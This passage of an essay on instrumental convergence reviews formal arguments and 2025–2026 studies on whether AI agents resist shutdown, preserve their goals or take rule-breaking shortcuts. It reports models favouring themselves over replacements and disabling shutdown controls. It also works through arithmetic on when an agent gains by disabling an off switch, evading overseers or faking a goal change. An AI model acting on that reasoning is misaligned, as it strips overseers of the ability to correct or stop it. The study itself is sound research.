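The agent that is easy to please prefers A because it protects against the one bad outcome, while the agent that is hard to please prefers B because it gives a better chance of the one good outcome. Tarsney's conditions allow a distribution in which nearly all agents are easy to please, and another in which nearly all are hard to please. We therefore cannot say which position agents are more likely to choose unless we know something about their goals.

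Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, avoids this problem because no agent can do better. Near-absolute power is almost as good. In the table, it is far better than A or B for the agent that is hard to please. The other agent still does slightly better in A, where it can already avoid everything it dislikes. Tarsney expects most agents to find near-absolute power tempting unless they already have very good prospects without it or the downsides of seeking it are very large.

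The chance of failure matters too. Suppose an attempt either gives the agent absolute power, with a score of 1, or fails and leaves it with a score of 0. An agent that is hard to please and already in position B should make the attempt only if the chance of success is above 50 per cent, and one that is easy to please and in position A should never make it. Tarsney says the most interesting calculation still to be done is how often agents would seek power when success is unlikely and failure would leave them much worse off. If future agents live in a world like ours, where even the strongest have many rivals, he thinks the convergence of power may be of little help in predicting what they will do.

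Tarsney gives convergence a more modest role in arguments about risk, without claiming that the goals of real agents are random. If most possible goals lead to some dangerous behaviour, and it is hard to check whether training has removed it, we shouldn't be extremely confident before deployment that it is gone. This argument doesn't need exact weights, but it does assume that checking is hard, and Tarsney is unsure how hard it will be.

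### Goals compatible with training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to model real agents more closely by counting only the goals that an agent might have learned. They divide states into those the agent visited during training and those it did not. They call the goals they count the *training-compatible goal set*, which contains every reward function for which the trained agent's action in each visited state was best.

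Their example is CoinRun, a game in which an agent runs through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end. An agent with the goal of getting the coin would have behaved the same as one with the goal of reaching the end, so both goals are in the set. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ran to the end instead of going to the coin.

Krakovna and Kramar then place a trained agent in a new state, where one action shuts it down and the others lead elsewhere. None of the states it can now reach, including the shutdown state, appeared in training. We can therefore rearrange the rewards of these states without changing any reward the agent received in training, and Krakovna and Kramar conclude that the rearranged reward functions are still in the set. This conclusion needs slightly stronger assumptions than they list, because if an action the agent never tried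 in training led to one of the new states, a high reward there could make its training behaviour a mistake.

In their model, the agent gets the shutdown state's reward only once, but it can collect the reward of some other states repeatedly. Suppose it can reach such a state in two steps and stay there. At a discount rate of 0.9, staying is worth 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 9 times that state's reward. If shutdown is the best choice, its reward must therefore be higher than the other state's, and swapping the two rewards makes shutdown no longer the best choice. At a discount rate of 0.4, staying is worth only 0.67 times the reward, so shutdown might still be the best choice after the swap.

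Turner and Tadepalli's theorem then applies to the training-compatible goals. If the swap works for nine states, at least nine times as many of these goals in each orbit favour avoiding shutdown as favour choosing it.

Krakovna and Kramar list six simplifying assumptions.

| Assumption | What it does in the argument |
|---|---|
| The agent learns a goal during training | Provides a reward function to rearrange |
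| Training picks the goal at random from the training-compatible set | Turns the share of goals into a probability |
| The numbers of states and actions are finite | Allows the theorem to count arrangements |
| No reward is negative | Ensures that staying on never costs the agent anything |
| The discount rate is high | Makes repeated later rewards worth more than a single early one |
| No training state is reachable from the new state | Keeps everything the agent can now reach outside its training |

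The ban on negative rewards matters. Suppose every state gives −1. At a discount rate of 0.9, shutting down gives the agent a total reward of −0.9, while staying on gives it −9. Swapping these rewards between states changes nothing, so the whole orbit favours shutdown. In the Pac-Man maze, an ending gives its reward forever, so subtracting the same amount from every state would not change the best policy. Krakovna and Kramar's result therefore depends partly on their decision to let shutdown give its reward only once.

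The proof also requires the shutdown state to be new to the agent. If the agent had visited that state in training and learned to enter it when asked, swapping the state's reward could contradict the training behaviour, and the proof would fail. The theorem therefore covers only agents whose training did not constrain the value of this particular shutdown. A real agent might generalise from one shutdown to another, but the model can't represent this, because it lets similar states have unrelated rewards.

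Forecasting an agent's behaviour by counting possible goals relies on the assumption that its goal is chosen at random. Suppose nine in ten of the goals compatible with training favour avoiding shutdown. If each goal is equally likely, the chance that a trained agent favours avoiding shutdown is nine in ten. But if training makes each goal that accepts shutdown nine times as likely as each goal that favours avoiding it, the chance is only one in two. Krakovna and Kramar ask for further work on how likely their assumptions are to hold.

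CoinRun is evidence against the assumption that training picks a reward function at random from the training-compatible set. On levels where the coin has been moved, far more functions in that set favour jumping on the spot or standing in a corner than favour running to the end. Yet the agent learned to run to the end, which is simple and closely related to what its training had rewarded.

A better weighting of possible goals would not necessarily make shutdown more acceptable to the agent. An agent that wants to reach the end of the level has a reason to keep running until it gets there. But we can see this from its goal alone, without counting other goals, and we can also see that the reason may disappear once the agent reaches the end.

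## Which behaviours appear at every level of ability?

Yudkowsky defines a convergent behaviour in terms of the best policy for each goal, so his definition applies only to agents that can find and follow such a policy. A program that presses buttons at random has no tendency to try to survive or gather resources. It is a counterexample to the broader claim people sometimes make, taken literally, that agents at any level of ability will try to do both. Agents can be weak because they choose badly among outcomes they could easily reach, or because they cannot reach the outcomes they would choose.

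### Choosing badly

The theorem about retargetable procedures, those whose choice shifts when their goal setting changes, requires very little skill at choosing. In an appendix, Turner and Tadepalli prove it for seven ways to choose among options. Four of them are familiar from the Pac-Man example: taking the highest expected reward, taking the lowest, picking at random with higher rewards much more likely, and picking at random among options above a threshold. The other three are:

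- take the option with the highest expected reward, breaking ties at random
- draw a fixed number of options at random and take the best of them
- pick at random from a top fraction of the options, such as the best tenth

A simple way to model skill is to have an agent draw several options and take the best of them. The more it draws, the more likely it is to find the best option available. Suppose the Pac-Man player chooses this way among three endings, the ghost, the apple and the cherry, and can draw the same ending more than once. Its chance of survival depends on how the ghost's reward compares with the rewards of the two fruits.

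| Number of draws | Ghost has the highest reward | Ghost is in the middle | Ghost has the lowest reward | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 44% | 67% | 89% | 67% |
| 5 | 13% | 87% | 99.6% | 67% |
| No limit | 0% | 100% | 100% | 67% |

The average is the same in every row. The player chooses based only on the rewards, and each ending has each reward equally often across the six arrangements, so the player picks the ghost a third of the time at every skill level. More skill makes the player's survival depend more on its goal, without making it survive more often on average.

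In this narrow sense, the tendency to survive holds at any level of ability. But every row assumes the player reaches the ending it picks.

### Leaving the first room

Montezuma's Revenge shows how important that assumption is. The player has to fetch a key and open a door to leave the first room.

One procedure that Turner and Tadepalli consider picks a random screen from all those the player could be looking at after 1,000 steps, with each equally likely. It then follows, without error, a policy that leads to that screen. If 99 in every 100 of these screens were beyond the first room, the procedure would leave the room at least 99 times in 100.

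A player that presses random buttons has no plan. Suppose only one sequence of twenty presses led to the key. With five possible actions at each step, a random player would succeed about once in 95 trillion (5²⁰) attempts. The real game allows many routes to the key, so the odds are better, but the player still has to do many things right before it receives any reward.

DQN, a program that DeepMind trained on dozens of Atari games, explores mainly by pressing a random button now and then. Turner and Tadepalli did not run it themselves, but infer from a published score of zero that it never got the first key. They then imagine rewarding it only for the keys, swords, torches and amulets it holds at the end. A player that stays in the first room can finish with a key or with nothing, while one that leaves can also finish with a sword, a torch or an amulet. If a reward function favours staying,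 swapping the key's reward with that of any of the other three items makes leaving better. So for a player that can reach all these items, at least three times as many arrangements of the rewards favour leaving as staying.

None of this affects DQN, because it never picks anything up. It receives zero reward whatever the items are worth, so its training goes the same way each time. A program that could explore just three more rooms would find the sword, and its behaviour would then depend on the rewards. Go-Explore, which Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues published in 2021, records how to return to promising places and explores from there. It solved the game, and Turner and Tadepalli think it would probably also explore well if it received rewards only for items.

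Agents with different goals can behave alike because the same plan works for all of them or because they all lack the same ability, so a test for convergence has to check that the agents could have done something else. If someone trained DQN with a hundred different item rewards, all hundred agents would stay in the first room because they can't get out. Without that check, the tester might conclude that staying there was useful for nearly every goal.

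Not every kind of exploration is hard. Turner and Tadepalli also analyse a program that chooses among five actions, each of which gives a fixed reward immediately. Suppose it tries a random alternative one time in ten and otherwise repeats the best action it has found. After 100 trials, the chance that it has found the best action is at least

1 − (1 − 0.1/4)^100 = 0.92

Even such a simple learner would therefore pick up a useful behaviour that takes one action and pays at once.

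### Foresight and patience

Many behaviours on the lists of Omohundro and Bostrom cost something now and pay later. Suppose an agent can take 1 point now or wait and take 3 points two steps later. With a discount rate of γ, waiting is worth 3γ², so it is the better choice only if

3γ² > 1, or γ > 1/√3 ≈ 0.58

At a discount rate γ of 0.9, waiting is worth 2.43 points, and at 0.5 it is worth 0.75. Longer delays require a higher γ. If the 3 points arrived after ten steps, γ would have to exceed about 0.90, and after a hundred steps, about 0.99.

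An agent with a discount rate of 0.5 takes the single point because that is the best policy for what it values, so its choice doesn't reveal a lack of ability. An agent with a discount rate of 0.9 that looks only one step ahead would also take the single point, but by mistake, because it never considers the 3 points. We could tell the two apart by letting both look further ahead, since only the second would change its choice.

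An agent with neither patience nor foresight may still gather resources when doing so brings an immediate reward. For example, a Pac-Man player that looks only one step ahead will eat the pellet in front of it but won't take a long detour to collect tools for later.

### Knowing that one can be switched off

Ghosts are part of the game, so a player can learn to avoid them without knowing anything about itself. Resisting an off switch as part of a plan takes much more knowledge. An agent has to know that it is a running program, that the switch would stop it, and that it would then be less likely to achieve its goal. It also has to know how to prevent someone from pressing the switch. AlphaZero plays chess better than any human, but its training games contain no information about the computer it runs on, so it cannot form such a plan, even though Omohundro's argument about the chess-playing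 robot applies to its goal.

Planning to get more computing power takes similar self-knowledge. Yudkowsky wrote on Arbital in 2016 that machine learning systems still seemed well below the level where such reasoning would appear. He expects a young AI to miss some of these connections, but once it understands enough, to avoid shutdown, resist changes to its goal and hide any hostile thoughts by default. On this view, a weak system's acceptance of shutdown is little evidence of how a stronger one would behave. This also makes the prediction hard to refute, because anyone can answer a negative result by saying the system wasn't able enough. To make it testable, its defenders would have to specify beforehand what a system must know and be able to do.

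Reinforcement can produce similar behaviour without any such understanding. Suppose a program plays games of ten steps and earns 1 point per step, but the game ends after three steps if it touches a certain tile. At first it touches the tile in half of its games, so half score 3, half score 10, and the average is 6.5. One common kind of reinforcement learning makes a program's actions more likely after an above-average game and less likely after a below-average one. The program will therefore touch the tile less and less often, even if nothing in it represents being stopped.

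The program can learn this habit only after the tile has stopped it in some games, whereas an agent that understood off switches could avoid one it had never encountered. The two would look the same to someone who watched them only near the familiar tile.

| Behaviour | What the agent needs |
|---|---|
| Turning away from a ghost in the next square | One step of foresight, or past games with ghosts |
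| Leaving the first room of Montezuma's Revenge | Enough exploration to find the key and the door |
| Giving up 1 point now for 3 points two steps later | Two steps of foresight and a discount rate above 0.58 |
| Avoiding a tile that has often ended the game | Reinforcement |
| Planning to get more computing power | Knowledge that it is a program and that hardware helps |
| Planning to resist an unfamiliar off switch | Knowledge of what the switch does to it, and a way to interfere |

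### Why strong chess engines agree more

Ability also affects how similarly agents behave. Yudkowsky writes on Arbital that two very strong chess engines are more likely than two weak ones to solve a problem in the same way. He gives no data, but a simple model shows why he is probably right.

Suppose a position has twenty legal moves and only one wins. Each engine finds the winning move with some probability, and otherwise picks one of the other nineteen at random. Two engines that each find it 95 per cent of the time will choose the same move about 90 per cent of the time, nearly always the winning one. If each finds it only 30 per cent of the time, they agree about 12 per cent of the time. Weaker engines agree less often because they make more errors, and those errors are spread across nineteen moves.

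The model relies on each position having a single best move. Two perfect engines that chose at random among four equally good moves would agree only a quarter of the time. Weak engines may agree more often than the model suggests if they share a bias, such as capturing any piece they can.

These engines all have the same goal, but convergence is about agents with different goals. We can add a second kind of player to the model, with a different goal and a different best move in the same position.

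| Chance that each player finds its own best move | Agreement with the same aim | Agreement with different aims |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (random play) | 5% | 5% |
| 30% | 12% | 5% |
| 95% | 90% | 0.5% |

Stronger players are more likely to choose the same move when their aims call for it, and more likely to choose different moves when their aims call for different ones. This suggests that if a behaviour is convergent, able agents with different goals should show it more consistently than weak ones do. If it depends on the goal, agents with different goals should behave more differently as their ability grows. Testing this would require varying both ability and goals, but studies of language models so far have mostly compared models or stages of training.

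### InstrumentalEval and the OLMo-3 checkpoints

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about computers and off switches, so they have relevant facts that AlphaZero lacks. InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 written tasks that Yufei He and colleagues published in 2025, tests whether models' answers show behaviour usually called convergent. It has six categories: evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, self-replication, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing aligned, and deception. The first three resemble items that Omohundro and Bostrom discuss. The other three are ways of getting around human supervision, which could serve many goals, but neither Omohundro nor Bostrom lists them separately.

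In one task, the model is organising a climate conference that influential sceptics plan to attend. The prompt asks how it would handle them, including any steps that humans might not notice. In another, the model manages a delayed project and has to report to a boss who may replace it. A second language model then judges each answer. The test therefore measures what a model writes about an imagined situation, and some of the prompts come close to asking for the behaviour.

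*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) used these tasks to follow one model through its training. The model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, is an open model with seven billion parameters, the numbers adjusted in training. Its developers trained it first on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning, in which a program checked its answers to problems in areas such as mathematics and coding and rewarded correct ones. The developers released copies of the model from different points in training, called checkpoints, and Alparslan and colleagues tested sixteen of them. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as instrumental behaviour.

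The rate rose from 25.0 per cent (19 tasks) after supervised fine-tuning to 46.1 per cent (35 tasks) at step 200 of reinforcement learning, then fell to 11.8 per cent (9 tasks) by the end. More than half of the rise came before reinforcement learning began, as the rate was already 38.2 per cent after training on pairs of answers. The peak at step 200 may be partly luck, because the five earlier reinforcement learning checkpoints scored between 34 and 41 per cent and the 95 per cent interval for step 200 runs from 34 to 58.

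The fall is better supported. Between supervised fine-tuning and the final model, 13 tasks stopped showing the behaviour and 3 started to. If training had made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2 per cent of the time. Alparslan and colleagues also report two tests on the scores themselves. Their abstract gives p-values of 0.015 and 0.03, but the body of the paper gives 0.009 and 0.02. All four are below the usual limit of 0.05, but both tests were for a decrease only. Testing for a change in either direction would roughly double the p-values, raising the highest to about 0.06.

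The judging is a bigger problem. Alparslan and colleagues had a second model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, score the same answers. The two judges agreed on 68.75 per cent of the answers on average, which Alparslan and colleagues call moderate. For comparison, the last column of the table shows how often GPT-4o would have agreed with a judge that never found any instrumental behaviour.

| Checkpoint | Instrumental, according to GPT-4o | Agreement with Gemini | Agreement with a judge that finds nothing |
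|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 25.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| After training on pairs of answers | 38.2% | 64.5% | 61.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% | 55.3% | 53.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% | 77.6% | 77.6% |
| Final model | 11.8% | 88.2% | 88.2% |

Averaged over all sixteen checkpoints, a judge that found nothing would have agreed with GPT-4o 68.3 per cent of the time, almost exactly as often as Gemini did. After supervised fine-tuning, the average gap between the two judges' scores was the same as GPT-4o's average score (0.303), and the two figures also matched for the final model (0.224). Gemini seems to have given nearly every answer a score close to zero, either because it applied a much stricter standard or because its scoring went wrong. Either way, the rise and fall would depend on GPT-4o's verdicts alone. Separate rates for each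 judge, or a sample of answers scored by people, would settle this.

Even if the pattern is real, a later stage of training is an imperfect measure of greater ability. Reinforcement learning probably made the model better at mathematics and coding, but it may also have changed how the model writes and what it tends to do. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that rewards for correct answers to mathematics and coding problems give a model little reason to seek resources or avoid shutdown, and may narrow the range of things it says. The final model might then be just as able to plan to do these things but less likely to write the plans down. Alparslan and colleagues also limited each answer to 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), so a checkpoint that reasoned for longer could have run out of space before it described a plan.

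Alparslan and colleagues also tested a version of OLMo-3 with 32 billion parameters. Its rate of the behaviour fell from 35.5 per cent after supervised fine-tuning to 22.4 per cent at the end of training, and was higher than the smaller model's at both stages. The behaviour therefore declines with ability if we measure ability by stage of training, but increases if we measure it by size. The evidence for an effect of size is weak, however. The two final models differed on 18 tasks, with the larger model showing the behaviour in 13 and the smaller one in 5, and a split that uneven would occur by chance nearly 10 per cent of the time.

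### Comparing stronger and weaker models

*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) tested Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters on InstrumentalEval. Each task ended with a short instruction that either encouraged the model to protect its ability to finish the job or told it to be transparent and accept being overridden. Qwen3 comes in an "Instruct" version, trained to follow requests, and a "Thinking" version, trained to reason at length before answering.

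| Version | Encouraged: 4B | Encouraged: 30B | Discouraged: 4B | Discouraged: 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | 71.8% | 81.7% | 4.2% | 2.8% |
| Thinking | 81.7% | 73.2% | 9.9% | 4.2% |

When discouraged, the larger models had slightly lower rates, but for the Instruct version the difference was about one task. When encouraged, the larger model scored higher in one version and lower in the other. Changing the instruction moved the rate by 68 to 79 percentage points in these four models, far more than changing the size did. Hoscilowicz advises against drawing conclusions from differences of a few points. Every version of the test also added an instruction, so the results show how easily instructions could shift the models' behaviour in either direction, not what the models would do without them.

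*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader comparison. The researchers gave 23 models the test scores of an older and a newer system and asked whether the newer one should replace the older. Each model decided twice with the same scores, once as the system in use and once as its proposed replacement. The researchers counted it as self-preservation if a model chose to keep the old system in the first role but install the new one in the second.

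Most of the models showed self-preservation in more than 40 per cent of cases. Migliarini and colleagues measured general ability with GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and found that self-preservation didn't depend on a model's score. Their figures give a correlation of about −0.2, so ability accounts for only around 5 per cent of the variation. Mistral-Nemo scored 35 per cent on the test and a non-reasoning version of Grok 4 Fast scored 86 per cent, yet both had self-preservation rates of about 77 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 83 per cent and had a self-preservation rate of 3.5 per cent.

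Comparing different companies' models mixes differences in ability with other differences in how the models were made. The same study also has a cleaner comparison, in which the same model gets more or less time to reason. More reasoning made self-preservation rarer. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b showed it in 69.8 per cent of cases at its low reasoning setting, 54.8 per cent at medium and 37.9 per cent at high. Qwen3-8B went from 85.6 per cent without its reasoning mode to 41.6 per cent with it.

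That result seems to contradict the idea that more capable agents protect themselves more, but the test may not measure the kind of self-preservation that Omohundro and Bostrom had in mind. On Arbital, Yudkowsky treats self-preservation as a special case of making sure that capable agents with similar goals exist in the future. If the replacement would do the same job better, an agent that cared only about the job should welcome being replaced. Thinking longer may help a model notice this, or make it less likely to argue for whichever role the prompt assigns.

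*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) observed what models did rather than what they said. It gave ten models routine computer jobs, each with an approved method and a shortcut, such as taking another team's budget or disabling a shutdown control. In most versions of the jobs, the shortcut broke the rules. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1 per cent). Lack of skill is unlikely to explain the low rate, because the models finished 98.9 per cent of the jobs when the approved method was available.

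Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took the shortcut, while Gemini 3.1 Pro took it in 16.7 per cent of runs and the lighter Gemini 3 Flash in 17.3 per cent. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues did not rank the models by ability, and two Gemini models are too few to establish a trend. The Gemini models had nearly the same rate despite their difference in size, while rates varied among leading models from different companies. This could be because a company's training methods mattered more than ability at the levels tested, but a sample of ten models is too small to rule out other explanations.

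## Which behaviours on the standard list pass the checks?

Each behaviour on Bostrom's and Omohundro's lists needs its own check of which goals it serves, how capable an agent must be to recognise that it serves them, and in which environments it is useless.

### Self-preservation

An agent's reason to keep running may last only as long as its task. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) notes that a program whose only goal is to win at chess has a reason to stay on until the game ends, but not after. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes a similar point about an agent fetching coffee. Survival helps it only until the coffee arrives, whereas an agent with broader goals has a reason to survive for much longer.

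A short task also gives an agent less reason to avoid being switched off while the task lasts. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each day that someone switches the agent off, and that a task counts only if the agent finishes it. This risk lowers the chance of finishing a one-hour task by about 0.04 percentage points, and a hundred-day task by 63. Now suppose the agent could disable the switch, but with a 5 per cent chance that people would notice and end the task for good. The agent should disable the switch only for the hundred-day task, because doing so raises its chance of success from 37 to 95 per cent, whereas for the one-hour task it lowers that chance from almost 100 to 95 per cent.

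Finishing a task doesn't always remove the reason to keep running. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, call this problem *entrenchment*. Like the agent that keeps a button pressed, an agent that has to make at least a thousand paperclips can always become slightly more certain of success by making more or checking again, as long as it never completely rules out failure. If the target were exactly a thousand, the agent would have a reason to stop making paperclips, but it would still have a reason to keep counting them to be more certain. Goldstein and Robinson think goals with a deadline may be safer, although an agent unsure of the time might still carry on. A small penalty for each further check would also stop the agent, as the penalty on extra cars did for the milk-carrier.

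An agent may also be able to leave its work to a successor. Suppose it would finish its job 90 per cent of the time and a newer system would finish it 95 per cent of the time. If there is a 2 per cent chance that the newer system has a different goal, handing over succeeds about 93 per cent of the time, so the agent should accept replacement. If that chance is 10 per cent, handing over succeeds only 85.5 per cent of the time, and the agent should try to stay. The broader aim Yudkowsky describes, to keep some capable agent with a similar goal in existence, is therefore a better candidate for convergence than keeping one particular copy running.

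An agent can also have several final goals. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that self-preservation may help with one goal without helping with the agent's goals as a whole. For example, an assistant might want to finish a report and also to stop whenever its user asks. Staying on after being asked to stop would help it finish the report but defeat its other goal. The paper adds that an argument for catastrophe needs the more specific premise that agents with a wide range of goal sets are likely to preserve themselves in situations where their actions would lead to existential catastrophe. We can infer little about those situations from the coffee example.

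### Is shutdown costly by definition?

*The Veto Variable* tries to avoid counting goals altogether. It considers goals that an agent can achieve only if it keeps operating for some time and its goal stays the same. People with the power to override the agent might stop it before it finishes. Write X* for how much of the goal the agent would expect to achieve if nobody ever used the override, v for how likely people are to use it, and d(v) for the expected loss. The agent can then expect to achieve

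X* − d(v)

which falls as v rises, provided that other things, such as the harm done by a typical intervention, stay the same. The paper's reply to Gallow is that this result needs no assumption about how goals are distributed. If a goal needs a period of continued operation, early shutdown lowers the agent's achievement "by entailment".

The paper calls its claim "nearly analytic", or almost true by definition, once all the conditions are in place. This seems right, but it means the claim alone can't show that self-preservation is convergent. A goal belongs to the class only if the agent has to keep running to achieve it, so the goal's content already implies that shutdown would prevent the agent from achieving it. To show convergence, someone would also have to show that most goals in a stated range belong to the class. The paper excludes goals that the agent can achieve by delegating the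 work or by starting a process that continues without it. The argument is still useful for judging a particular system, because we can often tell, without considering other goals, whether a job needs that system to keep running.

Another condition is that the agent sees no benefit in human intervention. Suppose an agent would ruin 20 of every 100 jobs by mistake. Its overseers catch and correct all of these, but they also wrongly stop a tenth of the other jobs. With the overseers, 92 jobs succeed, and without them only 80 do, so the agent has a reason to keep them. If it would ruin only 5 jobs, about 90 succeed with the overseers and 95 without them. So with the same goal and overseers, a weak agent can have a reason to accept interruption while a stronger one has a reason to avoid it.

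Even when an override would leave the agent worse off, the agent has reason to reduce that risk only if it can do so in a way that gains it more than it loses. *The Veto Variable* accepts that we can't predict behaviour from the direction of an incentive without knowing its size.

Self-preservation passes for long or open-ended goals that depend on the agent's own work, if the agent understands what shutdown would do and can prevent it without losing more than it gains. It does not hold for every goal, and it may fail even for a long project if a good successor is available.

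### Agents whose goal is to shut down

Goldstein and Robinson propose building agents whose only final goal is to shut down. People would make such an agent useful by putting obstacles in its way. For example, they could lock the shutdown button in a safe and offer access in exchange for completing tasks. If the agent learned to hack, it could open the safe itself and press the button, so the goal would also act as a trip wire for a dangerous ability.

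An agent whose goal is to shut down is an exception to the claim that agents converge on self-preservation. It should also be less prone to entrenchment, because it can't check anything after it shuts down. Goldstein and Robinson add that a thinking agent can be certain that it has not yet shut down, whereas it could be wrong about having made a thousand paperclips.

Small changes to the goal can bring self-preservation back. An agent that wants to shut down only temporarily may first set up defences so that nobody can permanently disable it while it is off. An agent that learned to press a shutdown button in training may come to value pressing the button, and disconnect the button from the power supply so that it can press it again. Goldstein and Robinson also consider the objection that these agents would manipulate people into shutting them down, but think their proposal can overcome it.

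Thornley (2024) proves three theorems in *The Shutdown Problem* which suggest that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even when this leaves them worse off in other ways. It is hard to make an agent leave the button alone because a small change in its values can give it a reason to interfere. An agent that values shutting down and carrying on at exactly 5 each has no such reason. If the value of carrying on rises to 5.1, the agent has a reason to prevent the button being pressed, and if it falls to 4.9, the agent has a reason to press it. Trying to control whether the button is pressed may therefore be more widespread than trying to avoid shutdown, and the agent's goal determines whether it tries to prevent or cause shutdown.

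### Goal preservation

An agent will usually achieve its goal better if its future versions share it. Arbital's example is Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he knows that more people would die if he took it. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proves a formal version of this. It shows that an agent never chooses to modify its utility function if it only makes changes that score strictly higher by its current one.

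The result depends on which goal the agent uses to judge the future. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) defines three kinds of agent. To see how they differ, suppose a machine can make 10 paperclips today and 10 tomorrow, but can change its goal tonight so that it bakes cakes tomorrow instead.

- A *realistic* agent foresees the baking and judges it by its present goal. Changing gives 10 paperclips and not changing gives 20, so it keeps its goal.
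- An *ignorant* agent also uses its present goal, but doesn't foresee that the change will affect what it does. It expects 20 paperclips either way, so it might change its goal by accident.
- A *hedonistic* agent judges tomorrow by whatever goal it will have tomorrow. It has a reason to adopt a goal that is very easy to achieve, such as one that gives a million points whatever happens.

To preserve its goals, an agent must be intelligent enough to predict that an action would alter its utility function, as *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* notes.

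### The timing problem

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that rationality does not require an agent to keep its goal. Arguments for instrumental convergence rely only on *means-rationality*, which is about taking suitable means to an end, and not on *ends-rationality*, which is about choosing ends for good reasons. The paper argues that an agent that abandons its goal does not fail to take a required means to any goal it has, because it no longer has the abandoned goal by the time the failure occurs.

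In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a critic illustrates the argument with an example. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She knows that unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. Suppose she doesn't press it. She paints on the first day, while she has the goal, and stops on the second, when she no longer has it. According to Southan and his co-authors, she is not irrational on either day.

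Southan claims only that an agent that dropped its goal would not be making a mistake about means. He doesn't deny that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and he doesn't predict that agents will drop their goals.

The critic replies that Marian makes her mistake on the first day, when she decides not to press the button. She still wants a blue wall at that point, and she knows that her choice will prevent it. Southan and his co-authors anticipate this reply. They accept that it would normally be irrational for her to deprive herself of something she will need, such as paint, but they make an exception when the thing she needs is the goal itself. The critic answers that means-rationality is about taking the necessary means to a goal, and that keeping the goal is one of them, so it doesn't matter that the failure comes later.

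Other commenters thought the argument applied only to an extremely short-sighted agent. A machine that counted only today's paperclips would have no reason to care about tomorrow's goal. Southan answered that his argument doesn't require short-sightedness. An agent could look ahead, see that it will no longer have the goal, and treat any later failure as irrelevant.

So the disagreement is about what it is to have a goal. Some wishes apply only while they last. Someone who wants dinner because she is hungry loses nothing if her hunger goes away and she skips the meal. Other wishes are about how the world should be, whatever the person later wants. Gandhi wants fewer murders even in a future where he no longer dislikes murder. Southan's argument works for the first kind of wish, and the critic's works for the second.

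Yudkowsky's definition of convergence covers only the second kind, because it uses a single utility function to score each entire policy, including what happens after the agent changes its goal. By that standard, Marian should press the button. The timing problem therefore reveals an assumption in the usual argument, but it isn't evidence that agents will give up their goals.

One commenter defended the assumption by arguing that developers are likely to build agents that judge the future by their present goals. Humans are roughly like this, current AI systems seem to be a little like it, and nobody has a good plan for building very useful agents that are not. Southan found this plausible, but noted that it relies on facts about likely AI systems, while the convergence thesis is supposed to hold even for a superintelligence unlike anything we know. Gallow's argument for a bias towards keeping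 one's desires gives the assumption some support without those facts, but only as a tendency.

### When a new goal serves the old one

An agent that judges everything by its present goal may still have a reason to change that goal. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) lists three cases from Omohundro. The agent may care what form its utility function takes, storing the function may use a lot of resources, or other agents may treat it better if it has a different function.

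*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) mentions an agent that changes its goals so that it will always honour contracts. Suppose a paperclip maker wants to buy wire on credit. It could make 10 paperclips if it later paid for the wire, or 15 if it didn't. A supplier who can read its utility function knows that it wouldn't pay and refuses to sell, so the paperclip maker makes none. If it first changes its goal so that it also values keeping contracts, it gets the wire and makes 10. The change therefore serves its original goal.

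In the model of Everitt and colleagues, a new utility function affects only what the agent's future versions are motivated to do, at least for realistic and ignorant agents. In the wire example, the new function also changes what the supplier does. But the supplier has to be able to verify the change. If the agent can fake the change, it does better by keeping its old goal, getting the wire and making 15 paperclips.

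Miller and his co-authors suggest that many kinds of highly intelligent agent might end up with similar parts in their utility functions for reasons like these. If so, their final goals would partly converge, which would challenge the thesis that intelligence and goals are independent. How far their goals could converge depends on how well agents can inspect one another.

Goal preservation passes the checks for agents that judge the future by their current goal and can predict the effects of changing that goal. It can fail when others can see the agent's goal and respond to it.

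### Cognitive improvement

A better reasoner usually finds better plans, so improving its own thinking can help an agent achieve many different goals. But improvement takes time and energy that the agent could use to pursue the goal directly. Arbital's list of strategies includes thinking efficiently and thinking fast, since many plans work better if they start earlier. According to Arbital, every problem also raises the problem of how to solve it efficiently, and working on that second problem may not be worth the effort.

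Suppose an agent can spend ten hours making itself 25 per cent faster. Including those ten hours, a job that would have taken 100 hours now takes 90, but a 5-hour job takes 14. The agent breaks even on a 50-hour job. Improvement can also stop being worthwhile partway through. If another ten hours would add only 10 per cent to the agent's speed, it would save only about seven hours on the longer job, so the agent should start work instead.

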